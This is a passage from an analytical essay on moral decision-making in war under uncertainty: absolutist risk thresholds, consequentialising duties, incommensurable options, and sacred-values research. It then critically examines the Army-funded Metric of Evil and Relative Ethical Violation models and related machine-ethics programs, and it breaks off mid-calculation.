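Another approach is to apply the ban only above a certain probability. Suppose Green forbids any strike with more than a 5% chance of killing a civilian, whatever the strike would achieve. At 5% or below, planners may weigh the risk against the benefits.

Setting the limit at 5% rather than 4% or 6% needs a reason, and Tarsney shows that a limit need not be entirely arbitrary. He imagines having a ticket to a big game and vaguely remembering a promise to help a friend paint her house. For someone who thinks promises are absolutely binding, the possible results, from worst to best, are breaking a promise, painting without having promised, going to the game without having promised, and keeping a promise. If the chance that he promised is at least 50%, painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach any given level of this ranking, and more likely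 to reach some of them. He should therefore paint, however little he minds risk. Below 50%, this argument doesn't settle whether he should paint.

A 50% limit is far too permissive for killing. It would also let a judge imprison someone with a 49% chance of being innocent. Tarsney accepts that an absolutist may want stricter limits for graver duties, but his argument doesn't supply them, so Green would have to justify choosing 5% some other way.

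The best-known objection is in Jackson and Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Two skiers are about to set off separate avalanches, each of which will kill ten people. A marksman can stop either avalanche only by shooting the skier. He believes he may kill a deliberate attacker but must never kill someone who is a threat by accident, and he doesn't know whether the skiers realise what they are doing. For each skier, the chance of innocence is just below the marksman's limit for shooting, so he may shoot either of them. But the chance that at least one is innocent is above that limit, so it seems he must not shoot both.

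Green has the same problem if it plans two strikes, each with a 4% chance of killing a civilian. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one strike kills a civilian is

1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, or 7.84%.

Each strike is within the limit, but the pair isn't. This conflicts with a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong": if one act is right whether or not you do the other, and vice versa, then it is right to do both. (The sum depends on independence. If both strikes rely on the same informant, and he is either right about both targets or wrong about both, the total risk may be only 4%.)

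An absolutist could accept the result and apply the limit to Green's total risk. Huemer thinks this becomes absurd when there are many acts. An air force that approved only strikes with a 0.1% risk would reach the 5% limit after 51 strikes and have to stop, however much good the next strike would do. It would also be unclear whose strikes to count. If each commander has a separate total, a strike forbidden to one may be permitted to another who has done less bombing. Huemer raises the same difficulty about juries, since a juror who had served before would need stronger evidence to convict than a new one.

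*Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, 2008) applies the limit to each potential victim instead. If Green's two strikes threaten different people, nobody faces a risk above 4%, so both can go ahead. But two strikes on the same street would expose the same residents to a total risk of 7.84%, so the problem returns.

Huemer also gives a more damaging example, which uses the rule that nobody may be exposed to more than a 10% risk of wrongful death. A soldier can end a just war in any of three ways. He can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the brother but allows the destruction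 of a city, because each inhabitant of the ten cities has only a 10% chance of being killed.

Tarsney's solution is to judge each choice separately. An absolutist won't tell one lie now to avoid telling five later, so it makes some sense for him not to add up the moral risks of his present and future choices either. Green may then order both strikes. If one bomb would destroy both targets, Tarsney still counts two choices, as long as Green could have attacked the targets separately. If Green could only attack them together, there is only one choice, with a risk of 7.84%, and Green may not drop the bomb. Tarsney admits that this is very counterintuitive, since the bomb, the targets and the people at risk are the same in both cases.

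A different approach is to ban only intentional killing. A pilot may be sure that he doesn't intend any civilians to die, even if he can't be sure that none will. Huemer replies that the pilot may still be uncertain who the people he intends to kill are. The men carrying ammunition for Purple may be soldiers, or villagers whom Purple has forced to help. As *Duty and Doubt* points out, soldiers often have to make life-and-death decisions without knowing who is a combatant. The pilot still needs to know how likely it must be that the men are soldiers before he may attack them.

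Some philosophers prefer to judge the whole system that creates a risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. On this view, people may drive past each other's houses because nearly everyone benefits from living in a society with cars. Green's operations would be much harder to justify to the Purple villagers, who bear the risk and may not want Green to win.

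The disagreement continues in more recent work. *In Dubious Battle* rejects thresholds for killing under uncertainty and recommends a broader decision-theoretic framework. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) wants to keep the absolutist idea that benefits can justify small risks of violating a duty but not large ones. He lists five requirements for a model of this idea and argues that each of the four leading theories fails at least one. His own model gives outcomes a "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts.

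### Turning duties into outcomes

Assigning a negative utility to killing civilians turns a rule about what Green may do into a measure of how bad an outcome is. Philosophers call this consequentialising. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it means ranking outcomes so that choosing the best one always gives the same verdict as the original moral theory. James Dreier's recipe, which Brown (2011) quotes in *Consequentialize This*, is to build whatever features of an act are relevant under the theory into the consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence, with lexical priority if the ban is absolute.

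Many people also think it is wrong to do certain things even to stop others from doing them. Suppose that Purple's soldiers will shoot two villagers unless Green's soldiers shoot one. If all three killings are equally bad, the best outcome is the one in which Green shoots. Avoiding this verdict requires a ranking that differs between agents, so that one killing by Green is worse from Green's point of view than two by Purple. The ranking may also have to depend on time, because an absolutist refuses to kill one person now even to avoid killing five later. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* describes an absolute ban on lying as a ranking in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies.

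Douglas Portmore, a leading defender of the method, holds that an agent may always bring about the outcome she has most reason to prefer. This outcome may not be the best from a neutral point of view, since a parent can have good reason to prefer that her own child be saved.

Portmore has also tried to accommodate acts that are admirable but not required. One of the theories he discusses uses two rankings. The first counts only the good of other people, and the second counts everyone but gives the agent ten times the weight of anyone else. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both. Suppose a soldier can save three villagers by giving up his life. This is better on the first ranking but worse on the second, because 3 − 10 is negative, so he may do either. If he could save 12, the sacrifice would be better on both, and he would have to make it. The multiplier of ten is arbitrary,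 as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. The theory also can't be reduced to a single expected utility, which would normally make one of the soldier's options compulsory.

Dreier and others have suggested that every plausible moral theory can be consequentialised. Brown argues that some cannot, even on a generous definition of consequentialism. He breaks consequentialism down into three conditions (agent neutrality, no moral dilemmas and dominance) and describes moral theories that violate each.

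A theory with a separate ranking for each agent violates agent neutrality. This matters to philosophers asking whether the theory is really consequentialist, but it needn't matter to a military planner, because players in a game already have different payoffs. Dilemmas are a more serious obstacle. Suppose Green has promised the villagers never to attack the village and has promised its allies to free it by any means necessary, and that breaking either promise is absolutely wrong. If every option is wrong, no ranking can reproduce that verdict, because a ranking of finitely many options always puts at least one at the top. Dominance concerns whether a theory's verdicts fit together into one ranking, which they can't if the theory prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

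In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) find that standard decision theory can accommodate plausible versions of the theories that oppose consequentialism, though other versions fit less easily. They conclude that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist, but not necessarily neutral between ethical theories either. They also ask whether a model that gives the right verdicts captures the motivation behind a theory. For example, a Kantian refuses to lie out of respect for the other person, not to avoid an infinitely bad outcome.

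For a planner, the more practical concern is how to assign the utilities. The general recipe for consequentialising a moral theory ranks the outcomes of permissible acts above those of forbidden ones, so the planner must already know which acts are permissible. Utilities can, however, help extend a theory from cases where the outcomes are certain to cases involving risk, which is why the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentialises his own theory.

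But a ban on every killing that is certain to happen doesn't determine how negative the utility of a killing should be. If no benefit is worth more than 100, a utility of −1,000 and a utility of −10,000 both forbid every certain killing. At −1,000, Green may run a risk of up to 10% for a large enough benefit, and at −10,000 only 1%. Two commanders who agree about certain killing could therefore disagree about almost every real operation.

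Expected utility also has trouble representing the wrong of risking harm that doesn't happen. Suppose a Green pilot bombs a building without checking who is inside, and by luck it is empty. A second pilot bombs an identical building after checking that it is empty. Someone who thinks the first pilot wronged the people who might have been there will give the two outcomes different utilities. The difference depends on how likely the first pilot was to kill someone, but in orthodox expected utility theory the utility of an outcome can't depend on its probability or on what else might have happened.

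### When neither option is better

A commander may find that two plans aren't equally good but that she still can't rank them. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. Under lexical priority, by contrast, she can rank any two plans, and civilians always come first.

In the village case, the ground assault and the air strike are equally bad on casualties alone if a civilian counts about seven times as much as a combatant. Suppose the commander thinks that any weight from 5 to 10 is reasonable and has no grounds for choosing among them. The assault's weighted toll is then between 3,565 and 7,065, compared with 5,000 for the strike, so she can't say that either is better. If they were equally good, any improvement to the strike would make it better than the assault. But if planners reduce the strike's toll from 5,000 to 4,900, it still falls between the assault's lowest and highest tolls,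 and she still can't rank the plans.

No single utility can represent this. If the assault and the original strike had the same utility, the improved strike would have to have a higher utility than both. The case also violates a condition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls expansion consistency, which requires that if two options are both permissible, then when more options become available, either both remain permissible or neither does. Both original plans are permissible at first. Once the improved strike is available, the original strike is wrong because it causes 100 extra casualties for no benefit, but the assault is still permissible.

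The commander can keep the whole range of weights and reject a plan only if another is better at every weight. A strike with 3,000 casualties would be better than the assault at every weight, so she could reject the assault. With 5,000 casualties, neither plan is better at every weight, and she has to choose on some other basis.

She also has to remember her earlier choices. If she starts with the improved strike, switches to the assault because it is no worse, and then switches to the original strike for the same reason, she ends up with 100 more casualties than under the plan she started with. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, a forum post on von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, mentions the best-known version of this danger, the "money pump". A trader offers a person a series of exchanges, and she accepts each one until she has paid to end up where she began. The commander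 can avoid such waste, even if some of her plans are incommensurable, by refusing to switch to any plan that is worse than one she has already given up.

### Sacred values in real conflicts

Laboratory experiments have tested whether people really refuse to trade some values. The participants, mostly North American students, tended to react with outrage when asked to exchange a sacred value for money, but their minds were relatively easy to change. Some psychologists concluded that such values are only "pseudosacred", and that people compromise when the price is high enough.

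Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with people who had a stake in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the issues, but the researchers classed as absolutists only those who rejected any trade-off, however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and about four-fifths of the refugees on the right of return.

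Each participant was then randomly assigned one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal to respond to. In one settler experiment, the basic deal was that Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state. In the second version, the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. In the third, which had no such payment, the Palestinians would also give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them. This concession was symbolic because the basic deal already kept the refugees out of Israel.

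The material incentive reduced opposition among people who weren't absolutists, as a bargaining model would predict, but increased both anger and support for violent opposition among absolutists. Ginges and colleagues found this pattern in all the experiments with settlers and students, and absolutist refugees reacted the same way. The small size of the payment can't be the only reason, although $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 for each Israeli. Another settler experiment offered a life of peace and prosperity without the threat of war or terrorism, and that backfired too.

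Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds of intense anger among absolutist students by nearly half, and the odds that absolutist refugees would feel joy at a suicide attack by about the same amount. Among absolutist settlers, the odds of intense support for a violent response fell by three-quarters, though the overall effect on settlers' support for violence was statistically weaker. Participants didn't think the concessions made a deal more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the deal probably doesn't explain the change.

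The deals were hypothetical, and saying one supports violence is different from taking part in it. The experiments don't show why the incentives backfired. People may have felt insulted, or suspected that anyone who offered so much was hiding something. Several offers failed, but people might accept a more extreme one, so the psychologists who call such values pseudosacred could still be right.

Scott Atran later reported similar effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians. Quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), he says that they also occur with values that originally had no religious content, such as Iran's right to a nuclear capability. The same team did this work, so it extends the original result but does not independently confirm it.

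A settler who reacts like this could still have a consistent utility function, in which giving up land for money is a worse outcome than giving up the land alone. But scoring land and money separately and adding the scores would not represent her preferences, because money counts as a benefit in most deals but as an insult in this one. This violates the mutual preference independence that Goodwin and Wright require for a weighted sum.

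Green could make the same mistake. If Purple's leaders regard the border province as sacred, an analyst who adds a cash offer to their payoff for leaving the village will predict that the offer makes them more likely to leave, but it may make them more determined to stay. The analyst has to include Purple's refusal to trade in the model to predict what Purple will do. That doesn't make the refusal morally right. The settlers and the refugees both held their claims sacred, and the claims conflicted.

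## The Metric of Evil

The Metric of Evil calculates which of two courses of action is the lesser evil. It gives each kind of harm a weight, from the death of a civilian to a broken national promise, and adds up the weighted harms. This assumes that enough improvement in one respect can make up for a loss in another, which the absolutists in the Israeli and Palestinian surveys refused to accept.

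### An Army proposal

Gregory Tackett proposed the Metric of Evil in 2009, in a draft report for the Army centre that develops aviation and missile technology. He defined evil as intentional harm that causes injury, damage or loss. Analysts would rate each harm on a severity index, estimate hardship and suffering, and classify each consequence as necessary, consequential, selfish or malicious.

The Army then asked a team at the University of Alabama in Huntsville to turn the proposal into a working model. Reed and Jones explain that the team broadened the definition of evil because Tackett's left out harm that a commander foresees but doesn't intend. By his definition, an officer who bombs an arms depot, knowing the blast will kill the family next door, does them no evil. The new definition covers any harm that someone intends or could anticipate, including damage to a society's infrastructure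 and violations of laws and treaties. It still leaves out animals and the environment.

The team also wanted to rely less on the analyst's opinion, so it replaced Tackett's "hardship and suffering" with things that a staff can count. The model has 27 kinds of harm:

- Nine are casualties. The staff count the killed, the wounded, and the captured or missing, separately for non-combatants, friendly forces and the enemy.
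- Four are civilian hardships: losing essential facilities, losing a home, losing a job and other economic damage.
- Nine are destroyed facilities, which may be essential, cultural or neither, and may belong to friends, enemies or neutrals.
- Five are major and minor violations of international law, major and minor violations of treaties, and broken national promises.

### The equation

For each harm, the user enters a low estimate, a high estimate and a confidence level, which is the chance that the true figure lies between the two. The user also labels the harm as intended, anticipated or neither. The "neither" label is only for judging past actions, since a planner can't list a harm that she doesn't anticipate. The user also chooses two settings that express how much certainty about the result matters to her.

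The evil of a course of action is then

*E* = Σ *n*ᵢ^*D* × *m*ᵢ^*F* × *w*ᵢ

where ^ means "to the power of". The amount of harm *i* is *n*ᵢ, and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The number *m*ᵢ depends on the intention behind the harm. *D*, the Diminishment Factor, controls how much each additional death or ruined building adds, and *F*, the Evil Power Factor, controls how much intention matters. Users can't change *D*, *F*, the weights or the values of *m*.

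The software calculates *E* from both the low and the high estimates and merges the results. It then subtracts one plan's evil from the other's to get the "Delta Goodness", which is how much less evil one plan is than the other. If the difference is small enough, the software treats the plans as equally evil, because the estimates are not precise enough to justify ranking them.

Reed and Jones's explanations of *D* and *F* don't always fit this equation. They write that a high *F* makes intended and merely foreseen harm similarly evil, but in the equation a higher *F* widens the difference. Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is 1 for intended harm and 0.5 for foreseen harm. A foreseen death then counts half as much as an intended one if *F* is 1, and one-eighth as much if *F* is 3, the value the team settled on. Reed and Jones also write that when *D* is below 1, each increase in a harm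 adds progressively more evil, but in the equation it adds progressively less, as with a square root. The equation is the better guide to the model because it agrees with their own conclusion that whether a harm occurs matters much more than how much of it occurs.

### Thirty-five experts and four cases

The team adjusted the weights, *D* and *F* until the model agreed with human experts as often as possible. Of the 35 experts, 20 were Army officers, non-commissioned officers or Army civilians. The other 15 were religious professionals or professors of subjects such as philosophy and history. Each expert studied two of four historical cases, which included the Warsaw Uprising of 1944, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the American war in Afghanistan.

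The experts rated one side's actions as much more evil, more evil, neutral, less evil or much less evil relative to another's. They first compared sides within each case, such as the United States and the Taliban, and then sides from different cases, such as the Cuban communists at the Bay of Pigs and the United States in Afghanistan. The team used the model to rate the same pairs and counted an agreement whenever the model and an expert rated the same side as more evil, even if one rating was "much more evil" and the other only "more evil". The agreement score was the share of comparisons that agreed. The team changed the weights in small steps until the score stopped rising.

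It did this twice, once keeping all 27 harms in the calculation and once letting weights fall to zero. The second version agreed better with the experts, and 24 of its 27 weights were zero.

| | All 27 harms kept | Best-fitting version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-combatants killed | 30% | 90% |
| Non-combatants wounded | 8% | 0 |
| Non-combatants captured or missing | 2% | 7% |
| Civilian hardship (4 kinds) | 12% | 0 |
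| Friendly casualties (3 kinds) | 4.5% | 0 |
| Enemy soldiers killed or wounded | 3.5% | 0 |
| Enemy soldiers captured or missing | 1% | 3% |
| Destroyed facilities (9 kinds) | 27% | 0 |
| Broken laws, treaties and promises (5 kinds) | 12% | 0 |
| *D* | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| *F* | 3 | 3 |

Reed and Jones report that the best-fitting version compared favourably with the average expert and did much better than random ratings. *Metric of Evil*, a project summary from the University of Alabama in Huntsville, also compares the model with military experts, other experts and non-experts. One version of the model agreed with the experts about as well as each of these groups did, and ranked slightly above the average for two of them. Tackett's version also did very well after the team calibrated it.

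These results are weaker than they sound, because the team tested the model on the same comparisons it had used to set the weights. If each of the four cases had two sides, there were eight sets of actions and at most 28 pairs to compare. The team could adjust 27 weights, as well as *D* and *F*. With that many adjustable numbers, a model can match the experts' answers without reflecting their reasons. In Dawes's student comparisons, fitted weights did worse than equal weights when researchers tried them on new people.

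The experts' answers had problems too. Some experts, especially those with a background in psychology or ethics, had difficulty with the team's definition of evil, and some used their own. More than half of the panel worked or had worked for the Army, and one of the comparisons was between the United States and the Taliban, so some answers may partly reflect which side the expert was on.

### What the calibrated numbers mean

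When *D* is 0.5, evil is proportional to the square root of the harm. If killing one civilian counts as 1, killing 100 counts as 10, and the hundredth death adds only about a twentieth as much as the first.

This would matter to anyone who used the scores for planning. If a staff scored two raids that each killed 50 civilians, the total would be 14 if it scored them separately but 10 if it scored them as one operation. Averaging the scores over probabilities would also favour gambling with lives. A one in ten chance of killing 1,000 civilians would score 3.2, the same as killing ten for certain, although the gamble would kill 100 on average.

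The square root also changes what the weights mean. It takes 165 captured civilians to match one civilian death, since 7 × √165 is about 90, although the weights of 90% and 7% seem to imply that about 13 would be enough. The share of an action's evil that comes from killing non-combatants depends on the numbers involved, although Reed and Jones say it is 90%. In an operation that intentionally kills one civilian and captures 10,000 enemy soldiers, the death contributes 90 and the prisoners 300.

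The zeros are even harder to accept as moral judgements. The metric assigns zero to wounding civilians and to breaking the laws of war. It counts capturing an enemy soldier as a small evil but killing him as none, so a force that shot its prisoners would get a better score than one that kept them alive.

The experts almost certainly didn't believe this. More likely, the harms rose and fell together in the four cases. An army that kills many civilians usually also wounds many, burns their homes and breaks the law, so the number killed can serve as a measure of the other harms. A harm may then have a weight of zero only because it added no information beyond the number of civilian deaths. The weights would fail where the harms don't rise and fall together, as in the village case, where one plan hurts civilians and the other hurts soldiers.

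Reed and Jones acknowledge that the dominance of civilian deaths could be an artefact of the cases and the small panel. They propose testing it on cases with very few civilian deaths but much more of other harms, or with similar numbers of civilian deaths but different amounts of everything else. They also contrast the 90% weight with the low regard for non-combatants in the survey of troops in Iraq. But most of the experts came from the Army themselves, so the difference may come from judging history on paper rather than fighting in a war.

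Reed and colleagues later suggested another interpretation of the result, that the experts considered only whether a side had directly intended to cause civilian casualties. They decided that the model was missing something. One participant suggested what it was by asking how many casualties would be justified in defending democracy, communism or the power of a warlord. The Metric cannot be used to answer this, because it counts the harm an action does but not its purpose. This led them to build the Relative Ethical Violation model, which starts from principles.

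### The village by the Metric

The Metric needs separate numbers of killed and wounded, but the village case gives only combined casualties. The exact split hardly matters for the best-fitting version. The air strike harms no civilians, and the 5,000 combatant casualties, the landmarks and the utilities all have a weight of zero, so the strike's evil is zero if nobody takes prisoners. The strike is then the lesser evil if the assault kills even a few civilians, and this would be true even if the strike killed 50,000 soldiers. If the assault only wounded its 700 civilians, the two plans would be equally evil under the model.

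The version with all 27 harms is more informative. The table below assumes that one casualty in five dies, that all 5,000 casualties of the strike are Purple, and that the estimates are exact. A higher score is worse, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| | Ground assault | Air strike |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting version, intention ignored | 10.6 | 0 |
| All 27 harms, intention ignored | 38.1 | 24.7 |
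| All 27 harms, foreseen harm counting one-eighth as much as intended harm | 5.1 | 24.4 |

In the second row, the strike is slightly better. The scenario doesn't give the number of people who would lose power or water when the strike hits the five utilities. If that number were above about 410, and the assault cut off nobody, the assault would be better.

Accounting for intention reverses the result. Green would intend the casualties among Purple's soldiers but only foresee those among the villagers. When foreseen harm counts for one-eighth as much as intended harm, the 700 civilian casualties become a small part of the calculation, and the assault is easily the better option. Many moral traditions treat intended harm as worse than foreseen harm, but they usually apply the distinction to harming innocent people. The Metric applies it to everyone, so it penalises Green for intending to harm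 enemy soldiers, whom the law of war allows Green to attack.

### Less evil is not the same as permissible

Reed and Jones concede that the Metric ranks actions but doesn't determine whether any of them is right or wrong. Both of Green's plans could be wrong, and one would still rank as the lesser evil. Because the rankings are transitive, a staff could use the Metric to rank ten plans, even if all ten were impermissible.

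They suggest solving this with paradigm cases, military actions that experts agree are clearly permissible or impermissible. Anything less evil than a permissible paradigm would be permissible, and anything at least as evil as an impermissible one would be impermissible. They cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement on research with human subjects, as evidence that bioethics has such cases and military ethics might too.

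Whether a harm is permissible depends on what it achieves, but the equation has no term for the good an action does. Suppose the experts agree that an army may bomb a rocket site, foreseeing that the blast will kill ten civilians, because the rockets would otherwise kill thousands. An officer who bombs a farmhouse for no military reason, foreseeing that he will kill one civilian, does less harm, so the paradigm rule would permit his act too. In the equation, the two bombings differ only in the number of dead.

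Such a model also gives the best possible score to doing nothing. Reed and Jones assume that the commander has already decided to carry out one of the plans, which avoids the problem in practice. But freeing the villagers is a moral reason to act as well as a military objective, and the Metric leaves it out.

### Categories that can excuse a choice

Tackett's version gave analysts more freedom to consider context. An analyst could, for example, label a death in self-defence as necessary and so reduce the evil assigned to it. Reed and Jones point out that the same freedom lets a biased analyst call his own side's harms necessary and the enemy's malicious, and then cite the result as proof.

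The Huntsville team's version is harder to manipulate because it mostly uses counts, but it can no longer distinguish self-defence from aggression. It still requires some judgement because the team never sharply defined the difference between a "major" and a "minor" treaty violation. With all 27 harms in the calculation, a major violation of international law has a weight of 4% and a minor one 1%, so relabelling a major violation as minor removes three-quarters of its calculated evil. In the village case, an officer could gain much more by describing intended harm as merely anticipated.

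Reed and Jones think a method from forensic psychiatry might help. Michael Welner wanted courts to have a consistent standard for calling a crime "depraved". His method is to collect features of crimes that people typically call depraved, use them to write a standard that doesn't require personal judgement, and survey the public to see whether they agree with it. Someone could do the same for "major" violations. Agreement on what "major" means would make the scores more consistent, though the public could agree on a standard that is morally mistaken.

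The weights come from one panel, so the model reflects that panel's morality. Another society could recalibrate it with its own experts, though Reed and Jones don't know whether it would work with experts from other moral traditions. They require only that anyone comparing two actions use the same weights for both.

### A score without reasons

The Metric shows a commander which plan is less evil but not why. Reed and Jones cite a 1985 article on why expert systems fail, in which M. Z. Bell argued that people are unlikely to accept a system that simply outputs "the answer is 42". Showing the commander the calculation wouldn't help much, because the equation doesn't represent how people reason about right and wrong.

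The best-fitting version chooses the strike because the assault kills civilians. That much is easy to explain, but the commander can't get a justification for the numbers behind the choice. If she asks why 5,000 casualties among soldiers count for nothing, the only answer is that a weight of zero matched the experts best. She can't tell whether her case is one of the exceptions in which the metric disagrees with the experts. An adviser who gave the same recommendation could at least say whether he had considered the soldiers.

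The designers built the Metric into prototype software but, out of concern for their responsibilities, would not declare it fit for practical use. A user who misread the output, or followed it without any moral judgement, could end up justifying a completely immoral action. Designers can write clear guidelines, but Reed and Jones admit that they have no well-tested way to stop users from treating a simple display as a certainty. They see a more modest role for the model as a prompt. If a commander prefers the assault but the strike scores better on the Metric, she has a reason to think again before giving the order.

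Their caution fits the evidence better than some descriptions of the model. The summary from the University of Alabama in Huntsville calls the concept "viable and practical". *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) goes further and cites the Metric, along with a medical program called MedEthEx, as showing that ethical problems can be solved automatically, though it adds that much work remains on calibration and uncertainty. The Metric reproduced a panel's rankings of four historical cases, but that agreement solves an ethical problem only if the panel was right.

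### McLaren's trade-off

McLaren's two programs don't give verdicts, so they avoid the problem of unexplained ones. Truth-Teller compares two cases in which someone has to decide whether to tell the truth, and lists their similarities and differences and the reasons on each side. SIROCCO deals with engineering ethics. According to the survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), the user describes a new case in a special coded language. The program then searches a collection of cases from the National Society of Professional Engineers, and returns the most relevant ones along with the relevant parts of the society's code of ethics. A military equivalent might show the Green commander the rule of distinction and three earlier assaults on occupied villages, and leave the decision to her.

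McLaren thinks a program can give moral verdicts only if it oversimplifies its inputs, and that otherwise it can offer only relevant information. Reed and Jones call this McLaren's Tradeoff and think the Metric supports it. The simplification comes from deciding which harms to count, which category each belongs to, and how much each matters, not from the count of 700 civilian casualties itself.

They test the idea further on MedEthEx, which Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson built to advise on medical dilemmas. Its inputs are judgements about how far each action fulfils or violates a doctor's duties, such as avoiding harm and respecting the patient's autonomy. The program learns to weigh these duties from cases in which ethicists agree. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) describes the method as inductive logic programming, in which a computer searches for a general rule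 that fits a set of examples. The rule states when one action "supersedes", or is preferable to, another.

MedEthEx learned that a doctor should challenge a patient's decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm or severely violate the duty to do good. A doctor can read this rule and disagree with it, which is an advantage over a weight of 90%. But Reed and Jones argue that MedEthEx also oversimplifies. Its list of duties may be incomplete, and "autonomy" may mean the patient's own choice in one culture and the family's in another. Someone also has to decide whether a patient's decision is fully autonomous before the program can start.

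SIROCCO also simplifies cases, since anything the user leaves out of the coded description can't affect the search. But an engineer who uses SIROCCO can still recall what was left out before she decides, whereas a verdict from the Metric or MedEthEx already reflects the omission.

Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, accept that machines probably shouldn't act where ethicists don't agree on the right behaviour. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they add that it is unfair to reject the whole field because of a few extreme dilemmas. Most ethical choices aren't about life and death. For example, a robot that cares for an elderly person has to balance reminding her to take her medicine against respecting her wishes and keeping its own battery charged. This is a good defence of machines in homes and hospitals, but it gives little support to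 the Metric, because commanders would want a moral score mainly for choices like the one between the assault and the strike, where ethicists are least likely to agree.

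## The Relative Ethical Violation model

The Relative Ethical Violation (REV) model compares two courses of action by the moral principles they violate, whereas the Metric of Evil added up 27 kinds of harm. Reed and colleagues stopped trying to measure evil because they thought the available definitions were too specific, such as a 22-level scale that runs from justified self-defence to "psychopathic torture-murderers". A violation is easier to define, since it needs only an action and a stated principle. But someone has to decide which principles an action violates before the calculation can start.

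### Choosing the principles

The team took candidate principles from four sources: W. D. Ross's list of duties, the standard principles of medical ethics, a US guide to the law of armed conflict, and the account of just war in the Catechism of the Catholic Church. A principle got one point for appearing in Ross's list and one for the medical list. The other two sources were worth two points each because they deal specifically with war. The team kept every principle that scored more than half of the maximum.

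| Principle | Score out of 6 | In the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Not harming civilians | 6 | Yes |
| Proportionality | 5 | Yes |
| Necessity | 4 | Yes |
| Prospect of success | 4 | Yes |
| Proper authority | 3 | No |
| Doing good | 2 | No |
| Not harming combatants | 2 | No |
| Keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, self-improvement | 1 each | No |

Prospect of success is a principle against causing harm for a lost cause. The team defines necessity and proportionality differently from the law.

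This scoring guaranteed that a principle would be included if it was in both military sources and excluded if it was in neither. The two sources also overlap, since just war theory is one of the main influences on the US guide. If all four sources had counted equally, only the principles on civilians and proportionality would have scored more than half of the maximum. The principle against harming combatants was excluded because it appears only in Ross's list and the medical one. The model can therefore count the air strike's 5,000 combatant casualties only as a breach of proportionality.

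### The weighted difference

For two courses of action, A and B, the model calculates

*V* = Σ (*v*ⱼ(B) − *v*ⱼ(A)) × *w*ⱼ

Here *v*ⱼ(A) is the extent to which A violates principle *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that principle. The option with the lower weighted violation is preferable, and if the weighted violations are equal, neither option is.

The rule printed in the paper is the reverse of this, recommending A when *V* is negative, which is when A has the higher weighted violation. Reed and colleagues describe a weight as the importance of adhering to a principle, so the printed sign is presumably a mistake.

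### Six dilemmas

To find the weights, the team wrote six scenarios based on events during or after the Second World War, one for each pair of the four principles. Each scenario forces a choice between the two principles in its pair. The last column of the table shows which option has the lower weighted violation under the weights the team eventually found.

| Historical basis | One option (principle violated) | Other option (principle violated) | Model's choice |
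|---|---|---|---|
| US submarine campaign against Japan, 1945 | Stop the blockade (not harming civilians) | Continue the blockade (necessity) | Continue the blockade |
| Kashmir dispute (the village case) | Ground assault (not harming civilians) | Air strike (proportionality) | Air strike |
| US operations in Afghanistan | Urban sweep (not harming civilians) | Rural patrols (prospect of success) | Rural patrols |
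| Sinking of the *General Belgrano*, 1982 | Sink an escorting warship (necessity) | Sink a transport (proportionality) | Sink a transport |
| Battle of the Bulge, 1944–1945 | Surrender unconditionally (necessity) | Launch a counter-offensive (prospect of success) | Launch a counter-offensive |
| Seizure of the *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Recover the crew by force (proportionality) | Seize a ship and negotiate (prospect of success) | Seize a ship and negotiate |

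Some of these labels are debatable. If necessity forbids force while a peaceful way out remains, surrendering does not seem to violate it, and the counter-offensive seems more likely to. The team may have labeled surrender a violation to account for what would be lost by surrendering, because the model has no term for the good that an action achieves or gives up. With this label, the model recommends an attack that has little hope of success.

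The participants never saw the labels. They read a description of each situation on a website and said which option, if either, was ethically preferable, and whether it was clearly or only somewhat preferable. The software showed the scenarios in random order and named the countries after random colours, leaving out red and blue because of their connotations.

The team contacted more than 1,000 people directly, and 141 took part. Of these, 86 counted as experts, 51 in military matters and 35 in the humanities. Participants classified themselves, and the categories were broad. Any civilian government employee could count as a military expert, and the humanities group could include counsellors and social workers as well as philosophers. Among those who gave personal details, 18% had combat experience. Participants spent an average of about 17.5 minutes on all six dilemmas.

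### The weights and the village

The team then looked for the weights that made the model agree with the experts most often. Two answers counted as agreeing if they favoured the same option, however strongly, or if both were "neither". A computer tried all 625 combinations of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the four weights, and then about 100 small random variations on the best combination. The best weights were 1.00 for not harming civilians, 0.65 for necessity, 0.25 for proportionality and 0 for prospect of success.

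In the village case, the ground assault violates the principle on civilians and scores 1.00, while the air strike violates proportionality and scores 0.25. The air strike is therefore the lesser violation. If A is the assault and B is the strike,

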